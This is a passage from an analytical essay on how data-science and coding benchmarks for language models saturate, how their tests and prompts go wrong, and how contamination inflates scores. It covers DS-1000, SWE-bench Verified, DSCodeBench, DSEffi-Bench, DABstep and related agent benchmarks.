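The much bigger difference is that HumanEval and SWE-bench have scores from later models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compiles SWE-bench Verified results for 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. The five released before 2025 scored between 16.8% and 49.0%. If laboratories had stopped reporting SWE-bench scores at the end of 2024, models would now appear to have stalled below 50%. The 59.9% score on DS-1000 dates from the same period, so it is weak evidence of what a 2026 model would score.

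Laboratories seem to have largely stopped reporting scores on the data-science benchmarks, although the evidence is indirect. AnotherWrapper (2026), another website that ranks models by published scores, had Gemini Diffusion in first place on BigCodeBench in August 2026, with 45.4%, and the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B behind it. These models are among the few with a score on that list, and are clearly not the two best coding models of 2026. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode instead, according to CodeSOTA (2026).

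Academic researchers still use BigCodeBench, but often with small models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, from October 2026, tests only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, to limit the effect of model size. Such studies add new scores every year, but not for the strongest models.

The closest thing to a DS-1000 score for recent frontier models comes from another benchmark, *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,000 tasks come from a collection of 17,257 Stack Overflow posts from 2021 to 2025 in which users wanted faster data-science code. With one answer per task, GPT-5.4 solved 66.9%, GPT-5.4-mini 62.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.3%.

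These tasks are harder than those in DS-1000. The reference solutions average 27.5 lines, compared with 3.6 in DS-1000, and each task has about 39 tests, compared with 1.6. An answer fails if any test takes longer than five seconds, even if the result would be correct. The scores therefore cannot substitute for DS-1000 scores, but they show that frontier models of early 2026 still failed a third or more of such tasks in a single reply. GPT-5.4 solved 65.3% of the pandas tasks and 76.8% of the NumPy tasks. Codex-002 also did worse on pandas than on NumPy in DS-1000.

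Gong and colleagues also timed the correct answers. Two pandas expressions can produce identical tables while one takes ten times as long because it calls a Python function for every group of rows. DS-1000 addresses this by banning loops in some problems. DSEffi-Bench instead scores each correct answer on a logarithmic scale from 0 for the slowest known solution to 100 for the fastest. The human reference solutions average 86.6, and the best model, Kimi-K2.5, averages 73.6. However, Kimi's average covers only the 40.2% of tasks it solved, which may be easier than the rest.

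### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark can stop being useful even when scores are well below 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks on which the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences. It calls such a benchmark saturated if those scores are also near the highest level the benchmark allows, and stagnated if they are not. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, whereas a saturated benchmark has little room left for any model to improve.

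To measure how tightly the top models cluster, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, both as fractions, and estimate the standard error of the difference:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

Here m is the effective number of questions, which they set to the square root of the actual number. They then divide the gap by its standard error and convert the result into an index between 0 and 1:

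R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the top five are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice the standard error, R is 2 and the index falls to about 0.02. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high, and at least 0.9 as very high. An index below 0.3 counts as low, and below 0.01 as very low.

The index covers only the first condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best model's score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, a mixed benchmark that its makers update regularly, the top five clustered just as tightly at about 79%, and the index is 0.99. The index is therefore higher for LiveBench, where scores have stagnated, than for Math-500, which models have nearly finished.

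SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly stagnation can end. In Amin's data, which end in March 2026, the top five models were within 1.3 points of each other at around 80%. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives these scores an index of about 0.99, and Amin wrote that the benchmark was running out of room. By June, the first five models Digital Applied names ranged from 82.6 to 95.0%, which gives an index of about 0.17. The benchmark could separate models again because two of them had moved far ahead, but with those two at 95.0 and 93.9%, it may soon saturate in the full sense.

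The March scores may also be tightly clustered partly because of how they were produced. Amin took them mostly from the laboratories' own publications, where each company can choose the tools and settings that suit its model. In the chart that Willison describes, the top five span four points, compared with 1.3 in Amin's data, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 75.6% rather than 80.8%.

### Which benchmarks saturate

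Akhtar and colleagues computed the index for 60 text-based benchmarks. It was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The sample includes HumanEval and SWE-bench but none of the four data-science benchmarks. The researchers selected benchmarks mainly from 61 of large developers' model reports, and generally required a benchmark to appear in at least five. The absence of DS-1000 and BigCodeBench fits the impression that laboratories rarely report them, but the researchers could also have excluded a benchmark because it lacked an up-to-date leaderboard.

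Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share with a high index was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the team analysed all the properties together. A benchmark's citation count made no clear difference after the team accounted for age. The team attributes the effect of age to developers repeatedly optimising against the same fixed target, which shrinks the gaps between the best models.

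Test-set size was the other consistent predictor, with larger sets less saturated. This is partly because the formula includes the number of questions. If the best model scores 82% and the fifth 78%, the index is 0.95 with 100 questions and 0.61 with 10,000. The finding does not show that models take longer to master a larger benchmark, but it is still useful to benchmark designers because more questions allow finer distinctions.

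Keeping test sets private to prevent contamination did not clearly slow saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial effect, so this result is not a good reason to publish test questions. Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated no more slowly than multiple-choice ones, but those written by experts seemed to saturate more slowly than others of the same age.

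### Applying the index to DS-1000

The top five scores on Eval Arena's list are 59.9, 54.3, 54.0, 53.2 and 52.8%, so the gap between first and fifth is 7.1 points. The formula works for these scores because each model gave one answer per problem, so each score is a simple average. A pass@k score for a larger k would need a separate error estimate.

For a benchmark with 1,000 problems, Akhtar and colleagues set m to √1,000, or about 31.6. This gives a standard error of 12.4 points, an R of 0.57 and an index of 0.72, which counts as high. Setting m to the actual number of problems, 1,000, gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an index of almost zero.

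| Problems counted (m) | Standard error (points) | R | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 (square root of 1,000) | 12.4 | 0.57 | 0.72 | High |
| 451 (original posts) | 3.3 | 2.16 | 0.0096 | Very low |
| 1,000 (all problems) | 2.2 | 3.21 | 0.00003 | Very low |

The same five scores thus make DS-1000 look either nearly exhausted or perfectly able to separate the best models. The index uses the square root of the number of questions because the 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the actual question counts, the largest benchmarks would get a tiny standard error and an index near zero almost regardless of their scores. Taking the root narrows the range of sizes so that all the benchmarks can share one scale.

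However, the square root greatly overstates the real uncertainty in a DS-1000 score, because it treats the 1,000 problems as if there were only 32. The standard error would then be about 12 points, so two models would have to differ by about 24 points for the usual 95% test to separate them. The test could not separate GPT-4o from Codex-002, which scores 21.3 points lower.

The true value of m is below 1,000, because many of the problems are variants of one another. Even if each of the 451 original posts counted once, the index would still be only about 0.01.

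Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on this choice. When they used the actual number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% kept the same level. The order is therefore more reliable than labels such as "high". Since 29 of the 60 benchmarks have an index of at least 0.7, DS-1000's 0.72 would put it only near the middle of the sample.

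The gap between first and fifth place also depends heavily on one model. GPT-4o leads by 5.6 points, while the next four are within 1.5 points of each other, so DS-1000 could be used to identify the best model of 2024 but not to rank the runners-up. Without GPT-4o, the top five would run from 54.3 to 51.2%, and the index for all 1,000 problems would rise from almost zero to 0.15.

### Comparing models problem by problem

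Every model gets the same problems, but the formula above treats the two scores as if each model had taken its own random set and one could have got an easier set by luck. Only the problems that one model solves and the other fails help show which model is better.

For each pair of models, Eval Arena's statistical test ignores ties and counts how many problems each model won. If the two were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any problem on which they differ. The test calculates the probability that equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

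GPT-4o solved 56 more of the 1,000 problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If their successes were unrelated, about 491 problems would be solved by only one of the two models. The lead would then have a standard error of about 22 problems, and chance would produce a lead this large about once in 90 comparisons. But strong models tend to solve the same easy problems and fail the same hard ones, so the real number is probably lower than 491. If it were 250, with 153 solved only by GPT-4o and 97 only by Claude, the standard error would be the square root of 250, or about 16, and chance would produce such a lead only about once in 2,500 comparisons.

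Both calculations use the same scores, but the second removes the noise from problems that both models solve or both fail. If the models disagree on 250 problems, a lead of about 31 problems, or 3.1 points, passes the 95% test. Without pairing, the lead must be about 4.4 points.

A paired test cannot separate models whose scores are very close. The second and fifth models on the DS-1000 list differ by 15 problems, which is less than one standard error even if they disagree on only 250 problems. Pairing also helps little when two models of similar strength solve quite different problems. No two models on Eval Arena's DS-1000 page agree closely enough for a very small lead to be significant. Because DS-1000 includes related variants of problems, the real uncertainty is also larger than the paired test assumes.

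Published percentages are not enough for this analysis, which requires each model's result on every problem. Eval Arena has those results for DS-1000, but tables in laboratories' reports usually leave them out.

### Where the ceiling lies

To tell whether a benchmark has saturated or merely stagnated, we need to estimate the highest achievable score, and the best model's score is a poor guide to that. For BigCodeBench, the human score of 97% suggests a ceiling close to 100%. For DS-1000, Eval Arena's data allow a rough estimate, since 88.8% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. A model that combined all these successes would score about 29 points more than GPT-4o. With more than a hundred models, some of the successes will have been lucky guesses or wrong answers that passed the tests, but hardly enough to lower the ceiling to 60%.

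Some tasks have a lower ceiling because the prompt does not contain enough information. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses this limit as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. R* is 1 if the prompt fully determines the right output and lower if it leaves anything open. A larger model cannot make up the difference because the missing information is not in its input. R* measures a share of uncertainty rather than a benchmark score, but missing information also limits scores. Suppose a tenth of the tasks ask for a sorted table without giving the direction, the tests accept only one direction, and both are equally likely. No model could then have an expected score above 95%.

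Majumdar distinguishes gaps that more information would close from those that depend on taste. Coding tasks with incomplete specifications have the first kind of gap. Supplying the missing detail raises the highest achievable score, which may be why the fuller BigCodeBench prompts raised scores.

Majumdar looked for such ceilings by applying Akhtar and colleagues' index to benchmarks in four areas. All the mathematics benchmarks with a high index had top scores near 100%, whereas most of the writing benchmarks had a high index and top scores well below the maximum. Writing tasks may have a lower ceiling, but inconsistent judges or a weakness shared by current models would produce the same pattern. To find out why models fail the remaining tasks, someone has to read the tasks, the tests and the rejected answers.

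## Unclear questions, weak tests and memorised answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 problems, of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every defect they reported. They found material defects in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

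Most of the defects were in the tests. In 49 problems, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned, and in 26 they checked behaviour outside the issue. The other seven had various faults. These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if nobody could solve them, no score could exceed 83.6%. Yet Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% in June 2026, according to Michels and colleagues. It failed about 25 problems, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had considered extremely difficult or impossible. Good guesses may account for some of these, but OpenAI also found that models have memorised parts of the benchmark.

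OpenAI audited only problems that o3 tended to fail, so the 59.4% is not the defect rate of SWE-bench Verified as a whole. That selection helped the audit find tests that reject right answers, but made it likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones.

The figure also does not apply to data-science benchmarks. SWE-bench takes its tests from each project's history, where a developer wrote them to check one particular fix. Annotators wrote each DS-1000 and ODEX test for its question, so question and test should match more often. The same kinds of defect still occur in these benchmarks, and data-science code also has a problem with library versions.

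### Questions with more than one right answer

One of OpenAI's examples comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The issue reports that a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses a root in one special case. The developer's change also fixed two other issues, and the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two, which they had not seen.

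*DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a DS-1000 problem as an example of an unclear question. The user is training a network to assign every pixel of an image to a class and wants to compute the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct classes. The post contains a long function the user wrote, two error messages and some discussion, but the reference solution just calls PyTorch's built-in loss function.

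Even with the right function, a model could reasonably return different results, because PyTorch can give the average loss over all pixels, the sum, or a separate value for each pixel. Near the end, the prompt says "Just use the default arguments", which means the average. Ouyang and colleagues are right that the prompt is long and untidy, but it does determine the answer. Without that sentence, a model that returned the sum would fail because it guessed differently from the annotator.

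BigCodeBench has less excusable cases, such as the shuffling task whose description and code give different default lists. A test that calls the function without a list can accept only one of those defaults.

Automatic screening does not remove all such tasks. Gong and colleagues used language models to filter the posts for DSEffi-Bench and then rate every task for clarity and sound tests. Two human annotators reviewed the 1,247 highest-rated tasks and discarded 247, or 20%. Some had ambiguous descriptions, and others had no solution clearly faster than the obvious one, which is a problem only for a benchmark that measures speed.

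### Right answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

A clear question can still have a bad test. In an issue from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, a user asks for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared. The developer who fixed the issue happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check its diagrams.

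OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, this time of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Human-supervised AI agents found 200 of its 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a task whose instructions specify a single space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

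The best score on those 731 tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were unsolvable, it should have stopped at about 70%. It went higher partly because some defects make a task easier. By the engineers' count, 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Michels and colleagues cite another audit, of the 30 leading SWE-bench agents, in which about one in five "solved" patches was wrong but passed weak tests.

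DS-1000 did much better on this point in its own audit, where only 1.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. The benchmark averages just 1.6 tests per problem, but the number of tests is a poor measure of how strict they are. The cross-entropy problem, for example, has a single test, which runs the code on 240 random numbers and 80 class labels. A program with the wrong formula would almost never produce the correct loss by accident, so a second set of random numbers would add very little.

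More tests help when code behaves differently for different inputs. A function may work on most tables but fail on one that is empty or has a missing value. Randomly generated tables may never include either case, so a benchmark needs tests specifically for them, however many ordinary inputs it has.

### Functions that come and go

Library updates can break correct code. For years, the usual way to add rows to a pandas table was the `append` method. Version 2.0 removed it in 2023, so code that calls it now fails with an error. Code written for a newer version can also fail on an older one. Version 2.1 added a table method, `map`, that applies a function to every cell, so a model that learned it from recent documentation may write code that fails on an older installation.

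These failures are easy to mistake for a lack of skill. When GPT-4 passed an outdated argument to LightGBM in CIBench, the evaluators classified this as a hallucination. Other library updates produce no error. In 2019, scikit-learn raised the default number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100, so the same line of code can give different predictions before and after the update.

Outdated functions appear to have had little effect on Codex-002's DS-1000 score, since it barely moved when the maintainers switched to newer libraries in 2024. But Codex-002 had learned from code written before 2022, and a model trained on code from 2026 may lose more points on the same installation. DSEffi-Bench gives a loose upper limit on the effect. Across its 16 models, 20.4% of all answers stopped with a runtime error, which is what calling a missing function normally causes. That figure also includes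 every other kind of crash, such as those caused by arrays with incompatible shapes, so outdated functions probably account for much less.

An evaluator could state the library versions in the prompt. A model that then used a removed function would be making a real mistake, because it had the information to avoid it.

### Memorised answers

Contamination raises scores, while the three faults above mostly lower them, except for tests that are too lenient. To look for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. GPT-5 had access to the task description, the reference solution and the tests, and a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much to the models it questioned.

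All three models reproduced material they could only have seen in training. Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the issue and the exact code change from only a task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library, and named the file and method. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for an issue from a short hint.

This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points they gained from it. GPT-5 searched hard for prompts that would bring out the memorised material, and a model doing the task normally gets no such help. OpenAI did find one case where memorisation visibly helped. The tests for a task from Django, a framework for building websites, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The task was one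 of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

The effects of contamination and bad tests on scores can therefore partly cancel out. Every model that relies on the issue alone fails an unfair test, while a model that has memorised the original fix passes it, so a higher score on such tasks is evidence of more memorisation rather than better programming.

For DS-1000, the best evidence on memorisation is still the original paper's comparison, in which Codex-002 scored nine points lower on problems altered to require a different solution. Since then, the benchmark, its solutions and the many papers that reprint its examples have had four more years to enter the training data of newer models. Repeating the comparison on a current model would be simple, because the benchmark includes both the original and altered problems.

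### DSCodeBench: longer solutions and 200 tests

In *DSCodeBench*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Ouyang, Huang and colleagues argue that DS-1000's solutions are too short to resemble real programs, that it has too few tests, and that its prompts are badly organised. Their replacement also has 1,000 problems but covers ten libraries, adding seaborn, LightGBM and the neural-network library Keras to the seven in DS-1000. Solutions average 22.5 lines, and each problem has 200 tests by default.

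To find realistic code, the team split solutions from DS-1000 and popular Stack Overflow answers into lines and searched GitHub for each line, which produced 807,198 code snippets. The team kept snippets that called library functions at least three times and came from projects with at least ten stars, then rewrote each as a standalone function. A language model wrote a script to generate random inputs for each function, and a separate request to a model produced the problem description. Four of the researchers checked and edited the final 1,000 problems.

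One problem asks for a contrastive loss, which is low when matching items in two sets have similar numerical representations. The function scales the two sets, multiplies them together, divides by a "temperature" T, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by 2T. Nobody could guess the 2T factor, so the description has to state it. A model that left it out would fail essentially all 200 tests, so a single test would almost certainly catch the error.

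Across the whole benchmark, the extra tests lowered GPT-4o's score by at most 10.5 percentage points. On average, 392 of its 1,000 answers passed every test, 105 passed some, and 503 passed none. With a single test per problem, only the 105 could have been wrongly accepted, which would have raised the score from 39.2% to at most 49.7%. The extra tests are worthwhile, but any single test would have caught most of the wrong answers.

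The tests also depend on the reference solution being right. Ouyang and colleagues assume it is and use its output as the expected answer, so any bug in the original GitHub code carries over into the expected answer. They report that the tests run 97.8% of the lines in the reference solutions, but line coverage cannot reveal such a bug or measure how often the tests reject a different but valid program. The DS-1000 audit is stronger evidence, though it covered only one model, because people read the answers and compared their own verdicts with the automatic grader's.

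The tests for plots are the weakest. A plot passes if its structural similarity to the reference image, a measure CIBench also uses, is above 0.5. A wrong chart with the right layout can therefore pass, and a correct chart with a different layout can fail. GPT-4o solved only 21.0% of the Matplotlib problems and 14.1% of the seaborn ones, compared with 59.1% for PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues see this as a sign that models are bad at plotting, but it may equally be because the measure rejects good plots.

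The DSCodeBench paper presents its results as further evidence against DS-1000, because scores varied less between repeated runs on DSCodeBench and larger models beat smaller ones more consistently. But the difference in variation is tiny. Over three runs, the number of problems solved out of 1,000 had an average standard deviation of about 5.5 on DS-1000 and 3.6 on DSCodeBench, and GPT-4o's results varied more on DSCodeBench.

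The results behind the argument about model size have a simpler explanation, which Ouyang and colleagues partly give. Models often returned empty or badly structured answers to DS-1000 because its prompts require them to continue existing code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 0.5% of the DS-1000 problems, or about five, while the 14-billion-parameter version solved 32.3%. The smaller model wrote 11.6% of the DSCodeBench functions correctly, so its DS-1000 score understates what it knows about pandas and NumPy. GPT-4o scored 45.1% on DS-1000 in this study, below the 52.7% and 59.9% it scored in the two comparisons described earlier. The three scores seem to differ mainly because each team prompted the model and extracted its code differently.

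The complaint about short solutions is the most convincing. A benchmark of three-line answers cannot show whether a model keeps track of a calculation over twenty lines, however well its tests work. But DSCodeBench has limitations too, because it removes all code that reads or writes files and often replaces error messages with an empty result to make the functions easier to test. DS-1000 prompts are untidy because people who are stuck write untidy questions, and a model that helps them has to cope with that.

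### Why GPT-4o's score nearly doubled

GPT-4o solved 20.2% of the DSCodeBench problems in the first version of the paper and 39.2% in the published version. The number of problems for each library, the average solution length and the number of tests are the same in both versions, but the average problem description grew from 276 words to 474.

| Model | First version (%) | Published version (%) | DS-1000, same study (%) |
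|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.2 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.7 | 34.2 | 42.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.7 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 14.8 | 22.9 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 15.5 | 22.2 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.4 | 11.6 | 0.5 |

The first version required each description to have an introduction, the first line of the function, the input and output formats, and an example. The published version adds a logic section that goes through the solution step by step. For the contrastive loss, the old description mentions normalising the inputs, taking their dot product and applying cross-entropy. The new one specifies the dimension along which to normalise and the notation for the multiplication.

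Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the increase, but the added steps are the most likely cause. They would help most where a short description leaves many ways to write the function. GPT-4o's score rose from 12.0% to 36.6% on pandas and from 14.5% to 40.5% on NumPy, but only from 52.5% to 59.1% on PyTorch, perhaps because the PyTorch tasks are closer to standard recipes. If so, about half of GPT-4o's score on the published benchmark reflects ability that the first version did not measure, because its descriptions did not fully specify what the reference code did.

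Rewriting the prompts raised scores by 19 points, more than twice the 8.5 points that separate GPT-4o from GPT-3.5 in the published results. The new prompts are fairer because they test whether a model can turn a written procedure into code, rather than whether it can guess a particular programmer's choices. However, they also leave less for the model to work out.

The SciPy results suggest that something else changed as well. All three OpenAI models improved on these 112 problems, with GPT-4o rising from 28.3% to 48.2%. But all seven open models got worse, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 22.0% to 3.6%. Three DeepSeek models of very different sizes each solved just three problems (2.7%). Clearer instructions should not have this effect, so the cause is probably how the team ran the open models or extracted their code. The drop lowers Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's overall score by about two points and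 makes the gap between open and closed models look wider than it is.

The published version also describes new precautions against contamination. The team renamed parameters, added or removed lines and rearranged the code, so that a model could not pass by copying a function from GitHub. They then compared the models' answers with the reference solutions and found a text similarity below 0.4 and a structural similarity below 0.5. They conclude from this that the precautions worked, but most of the answers were wrong, and wrong answers would differ from the reference anyway. A model that had memorised how a function works could also write it with different code. Comparing scores on the original and rewritten code would be a better test.

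### DSEffi-Bench: timing the correct answers

DSEffi-Bench, by Gong and colleagues, also scores correct programs by how fast they run. Each task has about 27 tests for correctness and 12 with large inputs. The team runs every correct program once to warm up, then times three more runs.

To judge whether a time is good, they need something to compare it with. They collected four answers per task from each of the 16 models, kept the correct ones, and added a solution by human annotators. The speed score of a program that takes time t is

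score = (log t_max − log t) / (log t_max − log t_min)

where t_max and t_min are the times of the slowest and fastest correct programs for that task. Suppose the slowest takes 1 second and the fastest 0.01 seconds. A program that takes 0.1 seconds is ten times faster than the slowest and ten times slower than the fastest, so it scores 0.5. Without the logarithms it would score 0.91, almost as much as the fastest. Differences like this are common, since the slowest program took at least 14.5 times as long as the fastest in half of the tasks, and at least 522 times as long in a tenth of them.

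The combined score counts each failed task as zero, so it equals the share of tasks solved multiplied by the average speed score on those tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Speed on solved tasks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9 | 71.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2 | 71.6 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1 | 54.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 50.5 | 56.8 | 28.7 |
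| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.2 | 73.6 | 29.6 |
| Human reference | 100 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

Correctness and speed are evidently different skills. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved many more tasks than Kimi-K2.5 but wrote much slower code, and the two had nearly the same combined score. Kimi also had the highest speed score, 76.7, on the 131 tasks that all six models in a closer comparison had solved, so solving only easy tasks does not seem to explain its speed. GPT-5.4 was second with 73.5. The tests use the human solutions as the standard, so those solutions automatically score 100% on correctness, which is not comparable with the 97% human score on BigCodeBench.

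The five-second time limit hardly affects the share of tasks solved. Only 1.3% of answers exceeded it, while 32.9% gave a wrong result and 20.4% crashed. The use of models to build the benchmark could affect the results more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the descriptions and tests, and GPT-5.4 rated them. A low rating on any point was enough to exclude a task. If GPT-5.4 gave low ratings to tasks it found confusing, the selection favoured GPT-5.4, which came first.

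What makes a correct program slow? Gong and colleagues compared the slowest and fastest correct programs for 868 tasks and sorted the differences into five groups:

| Cause of the slower program | Share of pairs (%) | Median slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding something the library already provides | 23.3 | 5.1× |
| A method that needs more computation | 20.9 | 11.6× |
| Unsuitable data format or needless copies | 20.2 | 2.9× |
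| A Python loop instead of an operation on the whole array | 19.2 | 10.6× |
| Heavy machinery for a light job | 16.5 | 14.4× |

The loops that DS-1000 bans thus account for only a fifth of the slow programs, and they come mostly from weaker models. Loops were the cause in 29.6% of cases where a specialised open coding model wrote the slower program, but in only 7.3% where a closed frontier model did. The closed models' most common fault, at 29.3%, was using a framework that took longer to start up and transfer data than to do the calculation. A list of banned functions written for 2022 models would miss most of these faults.

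Models can fix much of the slowness when someone points it out. Gong and colleagues gave two models their own correct programs, a record of how long each line took, and a guide to the five causes with examples for the library in question. After three rounds of revision, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's speed score rose from 65.0 to 77.9 and Kimi's from 73.6 to 88.3, but each model no longer solved about 2% of the tasks it had originally solved.

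DSEffi-Bench has no special protection against contamination. Its public posts date from 2021 to 2025, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trained on them and that AI may have written some of the recent answers. But remembering the accepted answer would help a model less with writing fast code than with writing correct code, because the annotators faithfully followed that answer's approach in only 17.5% of their reference solutions. They improved on it in 32.2% and used a fundamentally different method in the remaining half.

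## Agents working on real data files

Benchmarks for agents supply a folder of files and a question, and the agent has to explore the files before it can answer. In DS-1000 and most of its successors, the prompt describes the data and the model never opens a file. The agent also has to plan the steps itself, whereas CIBench's linked questions set out each step in advance.

An agent's result is usually a short answer, but it can also be a table of predictions or a trained model. Testini and colleagues describe DSBench, which has 466 analysis questions that end in an answer and 74 modelling tasks that end in a predictive model. The grader normally checks only the result, so agents can use quite different methods and still pass.

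### From seven files to a wrong answer

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 questions based on the work of analysts at Adyen, a payments company. All of them use the same seven files. The largest is a table of about 138,000 card payments. The others include a list of more than 1,000 fee rules, a file of facts about each merchant, and a manual that explains how the fees work.

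One question asks which fee rules applied to a shop called Belles cookbook store on the tenth day of 2023, and the answer is a list of ID numbers. Egg and colleagues print a complete attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models they tested.

The agent starts by listing the files and reading the manual. Its first attempt to look up the shop crashes because it has misjudged how the file is organised, but the second works and gives the shop's merchant category, account type and capture delay (how long the shop waits before collecting a payment). The agent then prints one fee rule to see what a rule contains. It looks for a date column in the payments table, finds none, and reads the table's notes. It then finds the shop's 37 payments from that day, which fall into 17 types.

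A fee rule can set conditions on nine properties. The agent's code checks five of them: the card scheme, the account type, the merchant category, whether the card is a credit card, and a code for how the payment was authorised. It submits the IDs of all 32 rules that match. These include all the right rules, but also some that apply only to merchants with a certain monthly fraud rate or sales volume, which the agent never calculated. The code also ignores the capture delay, which the agent had looked up, and whether the payment stayed within one country.

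DS-1000 could test any single step of this work, and the agent would probably pass. The agent failed because it did not apply a rule it had read five steps earlier. Egg and colleagues found that agents usually follow a formula if the manual states it outright, but often miss rules they have to piece together from several places.

### Twenty-three questions in 378 versions

The DABStep grader ignores differences in formatting. It treats "$42.00" and "42" as the same number, usually accepts lists in any order, and allows small typing errors in text. It gives no partial credit, so the 32 IDs score zero. Egg and colleagues compared its grades with those of two people on 75 answers and found no disagreement. They keep most of the correct answers secret to limit contamination.

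Of the 450 questions, 72 are easy and 378 are hard. In early 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on the hard questions, 14.6%, and scored 76.4% on the easy ones. Egg and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because they used standard prompts without tuning them for each model.

The hard questions are variations on 23 core questions, with different dates, merchants or thresholds. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses, since an agent has to get the same kind of question right many times. But an agent that works out how to answer one core question can gain about 16 tasks, or four points, at once. As with the rewritten problems in DS-1000, this widens the margin of error. For a score near 37%, the standard error is between 2.5 points, if all 378 tasks are independent, and about ten points, if only the 23 core questions are. A gap of five points between two models is therefore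 weak evidence that one is better.

### DA-Code, DAEval and DataSciBench

DA-Code and DAEval both date from 2024. *DSAEval* (2026), a newer benchmark paper, lists DA-Code as 500 tasks on varied kinds of data, graded by comparing the agent's results with reference values. The papers on the newer agent benchmarks described below all cite DA-Code, but their main results include no scores on it, so it provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

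DAEval, also called InfiAgent-DABench, has 257 questions about 52 datasets. A typical question asks whether vaccination rates differ significantly between countries that use different vaccines. It specifies the statistical test, the significance threshold and the exact answer format, so the agent has little to plan. The agent's answer must match the reference. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, has the best score on a cleaned version, at 92.8%.

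DataSciBench is closer to the older benchmarks and takes three quarters of its 222 prompts from BigCodeBench. It breaks each prompt into steps and checks the result of each one, with 519 checks in total. GPT-4o scored highest of the 26 models tested, with 64.5 out of 100. Most of the other models are small or from 2024.

That score gives a 65% weight to the average completion of the steps and 5% to each of seven other measures. Six of these are percentages, but the seventh, a language model's rating of the charts, uses a scale of only a few points. GPT-4o's chart rating of 3.91 therefore adds only 0.2 points to its total. GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, fully solved almost as many tasks as GPT-4o (66.2% against 66.3%) but scored only 45.9 overall because its completion rate was much lower. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on the choice of weights.

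### Taking the files away

*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether agents that answer questions about a dataset really use it. The study withheld the data files and gave five leading models only the questions from three benchmarks: DAEval, QRData (statistics and cause-and-effect questions about tables) and DiscoveryBench (questions from scientific research).

Without the data files, models' accuracy fell by an average of 86.8% on DAEval, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. These seem to be relative falls. If so, a model that answers 60% of QRData questions with the files would answer about 36% without them, and one that answers 90% of DAEval questions would drop to about 12%.

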